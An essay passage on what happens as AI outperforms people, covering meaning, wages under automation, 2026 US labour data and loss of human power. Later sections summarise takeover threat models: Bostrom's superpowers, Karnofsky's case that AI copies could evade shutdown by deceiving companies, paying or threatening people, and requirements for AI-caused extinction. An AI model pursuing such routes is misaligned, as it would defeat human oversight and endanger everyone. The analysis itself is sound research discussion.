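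The next champions may have even fewer wins. Tani (2026) wrote in August, in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, that players had finished 54 per cent of the games in the current world championship final, which began in December 2024, and that all the finished games were draws.

The draws suggest that differences in skill between the people no longer decide games at this level. A likely reason is that the programs now play so well that a person can add almost nothing. But the draws don't measure the human contribution directly, because no program in the final plays without a human partner.

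On this record, people still added something for a decade or more after a program had beaten the world champion. The delay could be much shorter in fields where AI is improving faster than chess programs did. It could also be longer in fields where people know things the AI doesn't. A chess program can see the whole board, but an AI that advises a company may not know that the company's biggest customer is about to retire. A salesperson who knows this can improve the AI's plan without being cleverer than the AI.

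### Would people still have a purpose?

*Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) predicts that many people could struggle to find meaning if they felt nobody needed their contributions, because work and creation have long been central to people's sense of worth. Retired people are a partial counterexample, since many live happily without a job. But they can still contribute in other ways, such as mending a neighbour's fence or teaching a grandchild to read, and a superintelligence with a suitable robot might do both better.

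Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* separates these two situations. In what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but people still have practical reasons to do things in their own time. In deep redundancy, most of those reasons disappear as well. With sufficiently advanced technology, people could still go running, but a pill could keep them fit instead. They could also acquire knowledge without studying, and a robot might even be better than parents at bringing up a child.

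Bostrom thinks people made obsolete by machines could still have pleasure and rich experiences, and could do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that carried it there would be no help. Other purposes could come from culture and relationships, such as continuing a tradition or keeping a promise to a friend.

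The philosopher Bernard Suits had made a similar case for games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He thought people with no practical needs left would spend their lives playing. But his book ends with a worry that some of them would decide a life of mere games was hardly worth living.

The most serious objection to purposes that people invent for themselves is that nobody else needs the results. A researcher who spends ten years looking for a cure that an AI could supply in a minute may enjoy the search, but it won't help any patients. If the researcher wanted above all to save lives, a harder puzzle is no substitute. People who mainly enjoy the difficulty would lose much less, which suggests that deep redundancy would affect some people far more than others.

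Another objection is that *Deep Utopia* starts too late. Bostrom assumes that humanity has already solved its practical and political problems, and then asks what would be left to live for. Someone who has lost a job and can't pay the rent has a more urgent problem than a lack of meaning. This is a good argument for dealing with the practical problems first, but it leaves open what people would live for once those problems were solved.

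In some activities it matters who does them, so a better performer can't simply take over. A motorcycle can finish a marathon course well ahead of any runner, but nobody would think it had won the race. Similarly, an AI might be wittier than an old friend and never forget a birthday, but someone who wants to see that friend won't be satisfied with talking to the AI instead.

Friendship can't, by its nature, be delegated, but this protects people only while others still want their company. Nobody is obliged to prefer human company, and if enough people came to prefer AI companions, some who would have made good friends might be left without any. Knowing that friendship can't be delegated would give them little comfort.

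Whether AI could make voters obsolete depends on why elections matter. An AI might predict how every citizen would vote and know better than they do which policies would make them better off. Some people value elections only because they tend to produce good decisions, and on that view a sufficiently reliable AI could make voters obsolete. Others think an election is how people authorise a government to rule them. On that view, even a perfect prediction cannot replace a vote, just as predicting that a patient would agree to an operation is not the same as asking.

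*Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* recommends designing AI systems that depend on human collaboration, so that human input stays valuable. But this could leave everyone else worse off. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who had its help, so keeping doctors involved for the doctors' sake could mean worse diagnoses. Doctors might also find little purpose in work they knew the hospital had arranged to keep them busy.

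Correspondence chess gives a small hint of how people behave when a machine can do the hard part of something they enjoy. Tani reports that entries for the preliminary stage of the world championship were about 23 per cent higher than in 2025, even though the final has so far produced only draws. But the number of people in tournaments that count towards a title fell by about 8 per cent in 2025, from 1,086 to 1,000.

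## Would people who are worse at every task still have paid work?

An employer choosing between a person and an AI has to consider cost as well as quality. People who were worse than AI at every task might therefore still find jobs, but the jobs might not pay enough to live on.

### Comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if the other work they give up to do it is worth less than what anyone else would give up. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith uses a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. The venture capitalist still hires a secretary, because an hour spent on deals is worth much more than an hour spent typing.

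Suppose an AI can produce either 100 units of research or 10 units of care with an hour of compute (computing power), while a person can produce one unit of either in an hour. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each unit of care it provides, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in care.

If compute is scarce and research sells for $1 a unit, an hour of compute earns $100. Its owner won't switch it to care unless care earns at least as much, which requires a price of $10 a unit. A person can therefore earn up to $10 an hour in care, compared with $1 in research.

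If compute becomes so abundant that an hour of it costs $2, the AI can supply a unit of care for $0.20, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the same thing. The person still has a comparative advantage in care, because the ratios haven't changed. But if land and energy are still scarce, and food, housing and other necessities cost $3 per working hour, the person can't live on the pay. A person could earn $3 an hour in care only if compute cost at least $30 an hour.

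Comparative advantage shows which job a person should do, but not what the job will pay. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, it also doesn't show how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

Improving the AI can raise or lower the limit on the carer's pay, depending on the task. If the AI became twice as good at research and the price of research stayed at $1, an hour of compute would be worth $200 and the limit would double to $20. If the AI became twice as good at care instead, the limit would halve to $5.

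### Will compute stay scarce?

Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything, but he doesn't think this is guaranteed. Something would have to limit the supply of AI without also limiting people. Compute could do this because human brains don't run on chips.

Some critics expect compute to become almost free. He replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which makes AI's best uses more valuable and keeps it expensive to use AI for anything else. The total value of AI may rise in this way, but a carer's pay depends on the price of an hour of compute. If the supply of compute grew a hundredfold while total spending on it only doubled, that price would fall from $100 to $2.

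Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the AI's price for a unit of care would drop from $10 to $0.20 in about 18 months. Care may well get cheaper more slowly, since it needs a robot, and Epoch AI measured mathematics, science and games of skill, which don't.

Compute is still limited, though. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, based on the leading models. Running around the clock, those agents would match the hours of about 140 million to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks. The world has more than three billion workers, so the agents couldn't replace everyone hour for hour. With efficient open models, however, the same chips could run billions of agents.

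Energy is a bigger problem for Smith's argument because people need it too. He accepts that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. He hopes that chip factories will limit AI before energy does, because the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years. But a factory that costs twice as much can still make computing cheaper if it produces more than twice as much computing power, as new factories have done for decades. Smith's optimism also depends partly on governments, because he wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

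### While some tasks still need people

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines take over more work. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first. The economy needs some of every task, so the ones that only people can do become bottlenecks.

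Automation lowers wages by pushing people into fewer tasks, where they compete with each other. But it also raises wages, because as owners build more machines, the things machines produce become plentiful and the remaining human work becomes more valuable. If machines could build every part of a house except the wiring, builders could afford to pay electricians very well, at least until other workers retrained as electricians and competed for the work.

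Which effect wins depends on how fast automation goes compared with investment. Suppose there are always harder tasks left for people. With the paper's illustrative numbers, its formulas give these results:

| Share of the remaining human-only tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent a year |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent a year |
| 9 per cent | 18 per cent a year |
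| 15 per cent | 6 per cent a year |
| More than 18 per cent | None, after a collapse |

If AI takes over up to 9 per cent of human-only tasks each year, workers gain from faster automation. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth because investment can't keep up. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse even though people still have tasks that no machine can do. The thresholds depend on assumptions about saving and productivity, and nobody measures the share of tasks taken over each year, so the table can't show which range the real economy is in.

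A sudden burst of automation could also make wages collapse temporarily. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages start to recover only around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. That recovery would do little to help workers with mortgage payments due in the meantime. Smith worries that a profession such as medicine might pass from people to AI and back within a decade, by which time medical schools would have declined.

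Korinek and Suh find that if people differ in the hardest task they can manage, the shrinking group who can still do the remaining tasks could earn more and more while everyone else's pay collapses.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes a milder split between cognitive and other occupations. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while other wages grow faster. This split is plausible as long as AI remains much better at desk work than at physical work.

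### When AI can do everything

Several economists use "AGI" to mean AI that can do all the work people do. This is stricter than the usual meaning, and surveys define full automation in other ways.

Korinek and Suh think human tasks may have a maximum difficulty, since the brain's computing power is finite. If so, machines will eventually reach it. In a scenario where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. In a five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. The economy then grows by 18 per cent a year.

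In this model, wages fall but stay above zero, and a worker ends up earning the same as a machine that does the same work. Putting the paper's starting values into its wage formula gives a drop from about 1.40 units to 0.50, or 64 per cent. Smith takes this as support for his view that people would never be entirely obsolete. But the model doesn't include a cost of living, so it can't show whether anyone could live on the lower wage.

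*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that with enough compute AI can do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. This is consistent with comparative advantage, although that principle seems to imply that AI should do research and leave care to people. If AI left care to people, research would keep growing while the supply of care stayed fixed. If care were a bottleneck, its price would rise until it was worth using compute for care as well. The cost of AI care would then determine what carers earn.

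His formula for the wage is

wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

In the earlier example, replacing an hour of a carer's work takes a tenth of an hour of compute, so the carer's hourly wage is $10 when compute is worth $100 an hour and $0.20 when it is worth $2. People who do supplementary work earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

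Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, would shrink towards zero as compute grew. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even at the higher figure, eight billion people would perform only 8 × 10²⁷. If the world's computers reached 10³⁰, labour's share would be at most about 0.8 per cent. Restrepo cites an eventual limit of 10⁵⁴ for compute.

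Wages can be a tiny share of a huge economy and still be a lot of money. Restrepo proves that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages will be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and went back to their old ways of working. If they produced more there than they earned outside, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy would already have made every such gain, so they must earn at least as much outside as they would produce in the zone. The proof covers only total wages, so workers whose skills used to be rare could still lose a great deal.

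This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two models have different starting points. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with machinery that raises their pay, while Restrepo's economy before AGI contains only people and their skills. Without machinery, Korinek and Suh's workers would earn 0.50 units, exactly the wage after full automation. Restrepo's guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds, since most workers today earn far more than they would without machinery.

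How suddenly pay falls depends on what is limiting automation. If the limit is compute, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually from one task to another. If the limit is a missing algorithm, a whole occupation could lose its wage premium as soon as somebody discovers that algorithm.

### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, adds resources that nobody can make more of. He uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

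Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. AI that can replace any worker counts as labour, so building more of it increases L. The wage is the extra output from one more worker.

Scarce land lowers wages slowly in this model. If labour and capital both grow *m*-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by *m*⁻ᶜ, where *c* is land's exponent. If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage, and technology that doubled productivity would restore it.

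Wages fall much faster if the number of AI workers grows without a matching increase in the factories and roads they need. With a labour exponent of 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour alone cuts the wage by about 94 per cent. Barnett considers this a real danger in the short term, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling America's railways would be a huge job. But AI could also speed up construction and research, and if it does, he expects wages to hold up for many years.

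In the long run he is more pessimistic, because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down with nothing to offset them.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a lower limit. If they fell too low, people starved, and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages up again. AI workers would remove that limit if they could run on less energy than people need to live.

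Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He guessed these figures rather than deriving them from the formula. The argument from physical limits does little to support the 20-year figure, which depends mostly on how quickly AI multiplies compared with everything else.

Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed resource makes the outlook for wages worse. When they give it 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, even in a scenario where they would otherwise rise forever. Automated research has the opposite effect and can raise wages again after a collapse. But in that version of the model, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is impossible, and Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to limit growth eventually. They don't model the two effects together, so their results don't show which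 would be stronger.

Restrepo replies that even if land is scarce, wages and income from land combined would rise, and people own the land. But they don't own it equally, so a tenant whose pay falls while the rent goes up is worse off even if the total rises.

### Why people aren't horses

Horses were still good at pulling things after the motor car arrived, but their numbers fell steeply. Smith explains that the land used for city stables and the time people spent looking after horses had become more valuable for other purposes. Comparative advantage didn't prevent this decline, and people who need land and energy that AI's owners want might seem to be in the same position.

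Unlike horses, which were fed only while they were worth keeping, people can own houses, shares or pensions, which might gain value in a booming economy. For this reason, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

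Income from property would support only people who own enough of it. The carer in the example works 2,000 hours a year, earns $400 and needs $6,000 for necessities, or $3 per working hour. To cover the difference, the carer would need $112,000 in investments that return 5 per cent a year. Many people have no savings and would need help from the state, charity or relatives.

Unlike horses, people can vote to tax the machines that replace them. Smith thinks most governments would limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before they let people starve. Markets alone might not prevent starvation. He mentions a famine in India that killed millions in the late 1800s, and historians think growing cash crops made it worse. Britain ruled India at the time, and starving people couldn't vote the government out. Voting would protect people only as long as they kept their political power, which might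 weaken once nobody needed their work.

If they did keep it, governments would have several ways to share the proceeds. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the income from it. Gene Sperling, an adviser to three US presidents, would rather use the revenue to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The government would set the wages for these jobs, so it could pay people more than an AI would cost to do the same work.

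### Work that customers want a person to do

Customers might also choose to pay people more than an AI would cost. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, includes the "relational sector" among the things that could stay scarce. This sector consists of services that people value partly because another person provides them.

Even a mild preference for human workers could let people earn a living. If a customer would pay $5 an hour extra for a human carer, and AI care costs $0.20 an hour, the person can charge $5.20, which more than covers the $3 for necessities.

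Pay for services that people will accept only from a human could keep rising with the economy. Suppose people spend 5 per cent of their income on these services and all of it goes to the workers. With an average income of $50,000, that is $2,500 per person. If the average rose to $1 million, it would be $50,000, although labour's share of income would still be only 5 per cent. Smith similarly expects people in a very rich society to pay $300 for a haircut without hesitation.

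Restrepo doubts that many such preferences would survive. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He asks whether parents would deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a wedding speech, which guests want to hear from the bride's father even if an AI could write and deliver a funnier one.

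It is harder to see how this kind of work could support most people, because personal service takes up the customer's time as well as the worker's. If most adults earned their living from one-to-one services for 40 hours a week, people would have to spend nearly as many hours receiving them. Small children and very sick people already get that much attention, but few healthy adults would want it. Concerts and classes take less of each customer's time per performer or teacher only if several of them work in front of the same audience, and they then need an audience that far outnumbers them.

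The customers also need money. If a few people owned almost everything, each of them would have to hire a large staff to keep everyone else employed. Workers could buy services from each other, but they would still need income from the owners to pay for food, land and energy.

Some jobs might stay human because society insists on it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there were enough of them, wages would keep growing even after AI could do everything. But it might become hard to defend human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer, and a robot priest might be indistinguishable from a human one. Keeping work human can also greatly reduce output. When Korinek and Suh simulated a government that slowed automation to maximise wage growth, society eventually gave up almost all the output it could have had.

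Current employment in care doesn't show how strongly patients prefer people to machines. According to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), health care accounted for more than a third of the 861,000 jobs that American employers added from January to October. The population is ageing, and patients rarely have a choice because machines can't yet do most hands-on care.

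### The American labour market in late 2026

AI can't yet do most jobs from start to finish, so recent data can show only the effects of partial automation. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

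The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use a lot of AI was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. This pattern is what we would expect if AI is taking over routine junior work, but the researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain some of the gap.

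The size of the gap depends heavily on the method and the assumed trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* counts twice as many missing jobs as the November report's 1.5 million by comparing employment in finance, information, and professional and business services with its trend before the pandemic. About two million of those jobs are in professional and business services, so the gap extends beyond technology companies. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than the November report assumes, that report's estimate would fall by nearly a third.

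There is no mass unemployment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but the unemployment rate was the lowest since January 2025. The rate can make the job market look better than it is, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and 178,000 people left the workforce that month. Retirement and the government's immigration crackdown have also reduced the number of people competing for jobs. Investment in AI has created work in factories and construction.

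Labour's share of US income has fallen to a record low. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) reports that a separate measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics is also at a record low of 52.8 per cent.

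The fall is in the direction Restrepo predicts, but it began long before modern AI, after labour's share peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970. Economists blame earlier technology, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Some of the decline is due to accounting, since many partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their pay as business profits. Workers as a group haven't become poorer. Hourly pay and benefits have risen 25 per cent after inflation since the end of 2000, though productivity has risen 66 per cent.

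AI may have contributed to the recent drop in labour's share of income. The boom in AI investment has produced enormous profits at technology companies, which employ relatively few people. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis also suggests that AI is taking over some tasks of highly paid workers, so a computer science graduate might still find a job, but one that pays less. Neither the missing jobs nor the drop in labour's share shows that AI is the cause, because something else could have reduced hiring or raised profits.

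*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) comes closer to testing for a cause. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations by how much their tasks appear in people's actual use of Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations with heavy use, but they found no effect on employment. The lowest earners lost most and the highest earners showed no significant effect, the opposite of what we would expect from Karabarbounis's explanation. The study comes from Apollo, an investment firm, and can't rule out that something else held back pay in the same occupations at the same time.

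## How far must AI surpass people before they lose power?

Governments could tax AI's owners to support people whose work no longer earns a living, but they might not do so unless those people still had some power over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people as disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. People could be disempowered in this sense and still live comfortably.

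The level of capability AI would need depends on how people lost power. An AI that seized control would have to defeat everyone who resisted it. If people handed over control a little at a time, the AI might only have to be cheaper than the officials and soldiers it replaced.

### Which abilities bring power?

Being the world's best poet or Go player wouldn't help an AI take over a country. Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would, which *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes, summarises:

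| Superpower | How it could help an AI gain control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Developing weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for a takeover |

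Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation in that area. An AI that outperformed every individual hacker would not qualify if the world's security engineers, with AI of their own, could usually keep it out. But an AI that was very good at AI research might use that skill to give itself others it lacked, such as social skills.

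At the NDTV World Summit in 2026, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, singled out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as especially important in a system that might not reliably follow human intentions.

AI's record on these three is uneven. It has changed people's opinions more than champion debaters could, but changing someone's view of a policy is easier than persuading a guard to break the law. In cybersecurity, models have helped find new weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking ability.

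AI looks weaker at strategy. It can forecast events a few months ahead about as well as superforecasters, but Binder compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Turner expects AI to improve at strategy if people give it jobs such as running a company.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom argues that people dominate other animals because of a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. One possible explanation is that people became powerful because each generation could build on what the last had learned. If so, AI has a head start, because language models learn from much of what people have written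 down.

Power also depends on what other people will tolerate. One member of the reading group worried about an AI that gathered trillions of dollars by trading shares, and another replied that the world would shut the stock markets first. Even an AI that traded better than anyone else could lose everything if people changed the market's rules.

### Could human-level AI be enough?

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to overpower humanity. AIs that could do only what a skilled person can do from a computer might win through numbers, because developing such a system takes far more computing than running it:

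copies that can run for a year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky assumes that training an AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running a copy of it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the number would fall to 30 million.

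Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run a similar number of agents. But those chips belong to many owners, and today's agents can't do everything a skilled remote worker can.

Numbers alone wouldn't make these AIs dangerous. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that they want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it. If each company's AIs served that company, they would often be on opposite sides, like rival armies today. He replies that this balance wouldn't protect people if AIs everywhere had goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to cooperate, which is true but restates his assumption. Cooperation seems more likely among copies of one model, which would presumably share goals, than among models from rival companies.

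The AIs would also have to stop people from switching them off. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or deceive a company about what its servers were doing. An AI with no body could earn money, operate military equipment remotely and pay or threaten people to act for it. All this takes persuasion, planning and hacking, so an army of human-level AIs would still need the skills on Turner's list.

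Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that AI could take control of the planet today if it had three more things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole chain that produces AI. He points out that people came to dominate other animals without being better at everything.

Smith is probably right that an AI could take over without being good at choosing films. But most of the difficulty is in his three additions. AI has done badly in tests of long-term memory and housework, and making chips still takes a great many people. His list is more useful as advice to governments, because he suggests they could keep control by restricting any of the three.

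Killing everyone would be harder than taking power. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, lists four things an AI would need for that:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without human support

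None of these requires superiority in every field. An AI whose only goal was to rule would not need the fourth, because it could force people to keep the power stations running.

### When refusing to use AI means losing

People could also give up power without any AI trying to take it. In *The Guardian* in July 2023, Ajeya Cotra described an "obsolescence regime" in which competition would push people to do this.

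Imagine two companies of equal size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other insists on human approval and grows by 5 per cent. After 15 years the first will be twice the size of the second. The second company's managers may see this coming and drop the approvals, even if they would prefer to keep them.

People can rely on a technology without losing power to it. Airlines couldn't compete without computers, but their managers still decide where to fly. The managers would lose that power in practice if overruling the computers cost more than the airline could afford. This becomes more likely as AI improves, because people who can overrule a system that outperforms them often make its results worse.

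War could force people to hand decisions to AI faster than business does. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that armed forces don't necessarily want to take people out of decisions, but may feel they have to if an enemy's machines decide faster. Faster decisions can win battles and still lead to disaster. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and Scharre asks what an AI would have done in his place.

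So far, competition hasn't made the US military adopt AI as fast as this argument might suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, urges the Defense Department to recruit more people with AI skills and to reward staff for taking more operational risk. It also lists testing as a barrier to adoption. An army can be slow to change for years in peacetime without losing anything, so this delay is weak evidence about what would happen in a long war between equals.

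### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a second route that also doesn't require any AI to seek power. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed, and that AI could remove it.

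In the economy, a café serves good coffee because its customers can pay for it, mostly out of their wages. If AI does the work, the money goes to AI's owners instead, and companies will produce what those owners want, or what AI systems choose when they do the buying. Competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI, and so does regulation, since an employer has to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for a person but not for a program. The change can begin even before AI takes over a job. A student who expects AI to take over accounting has little reason to study it, which leaves fewer people able to do the job later.

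People might get richer throughout this process. If their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of the economy would fall from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even their basic needs, because AI's owners or the AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has always needed people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to each other's work could keep such an ideology going without healthy human followers. They could also develop harmful ideas faster than people can learn to resist them.

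Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of an idea spreading through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users could then get an unrelated model from Meta to behave like Sydney with a few lines of text. The harm was minor and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows only that a cultural pattern can pass easily from one AI to another.

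The state could change most. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can order. An automated army would obey unless someone had designed it to refuse, and automated surveillance could prevent protests.

Countries that rely on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. Their rulers depend less on taxes and can often ignore their citizens. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. The comparison may also understate how much power people would lose, because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and offices.

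Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other. A company that profits from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising to promote more of it, as tobacco companies once did for cigarettes. A universal income would help people who had lost their wages, but it would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

For any of this to happen, AI would have to be better value than ordinary workers, officials and soldiers across most of what institutions need, though it wouldn't have to outperform the best people. It would need great breadth, but much less skill than Bostrom's superpowers require.

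### Would ownership and the vote protect people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people don't need wages to have economic power. They own the companies, and as long as AI systems can't own property, all the income from the AIs' work goes to people. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. Davidson thinks people with money would also continue to shape culture, since they would be paying for it.

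Davidson doesn't expect most people to keep their power, because only a small fraction own much capital. But he doubts that the owners and rulers would lose theirs if AI is aligned, here meaning that it does what its owners want. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control, and such a small group should be able to agree on a way to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

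This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power. It is much less reassuring for an ordinary citizen, who would lose power whether it went to machines or to a few dozen people.

Jan Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that property rights are only as secure as the government that enforces them. People who can work can recover from losing their savings, but people who live entirely on investments may not. He also argues that people can keep formal power without having real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or spends, or on what. An AI that worked for a government department might similarly serve the department's interests while the minister signed whatever it produced.

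Another participant in the discussion disputes the comparison with kings. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after defying Parliament, so the crown didn't just lose power gradually. If people lost power to AI in the same way, it would look more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss. The history does support Kulveit's narrower point that a title can survive long after the power behind it has gone. But it also suggests that people with real power notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it.

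Most pensioners have stopped working, yet governments in rich democracies pay them large sums and are afraid to cut the payments. This suggests that political rights can outlast economic usefulness. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and police officers who are their children and who expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether the vote would protect a whole population that the state could do without.

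The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, vote and sometimes riot. They may do so before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its collapse by withdrawing their money. He therefore expects reversals and serious conflict where others predict a steady decline.

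Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance is hard to sustain, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Binder adds that if one country bans the robots, its rivals will gain a much larger industrial base. Resistance could still change the outcome, especially if it came while governments needed their citizens, but Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely it is to succeed.

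Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is always a loss. People who hire a good lawyer get more of what they want, though they make fewer of the decisions themselves. The same could be true of people who rely on an AI that understands their interests and serves them faithfully. But a client can dismiss a lawyer, and if people couldn't dismiss the AI, they would not be in charge, even if it looked after them well.

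### Could AI keep going without people?

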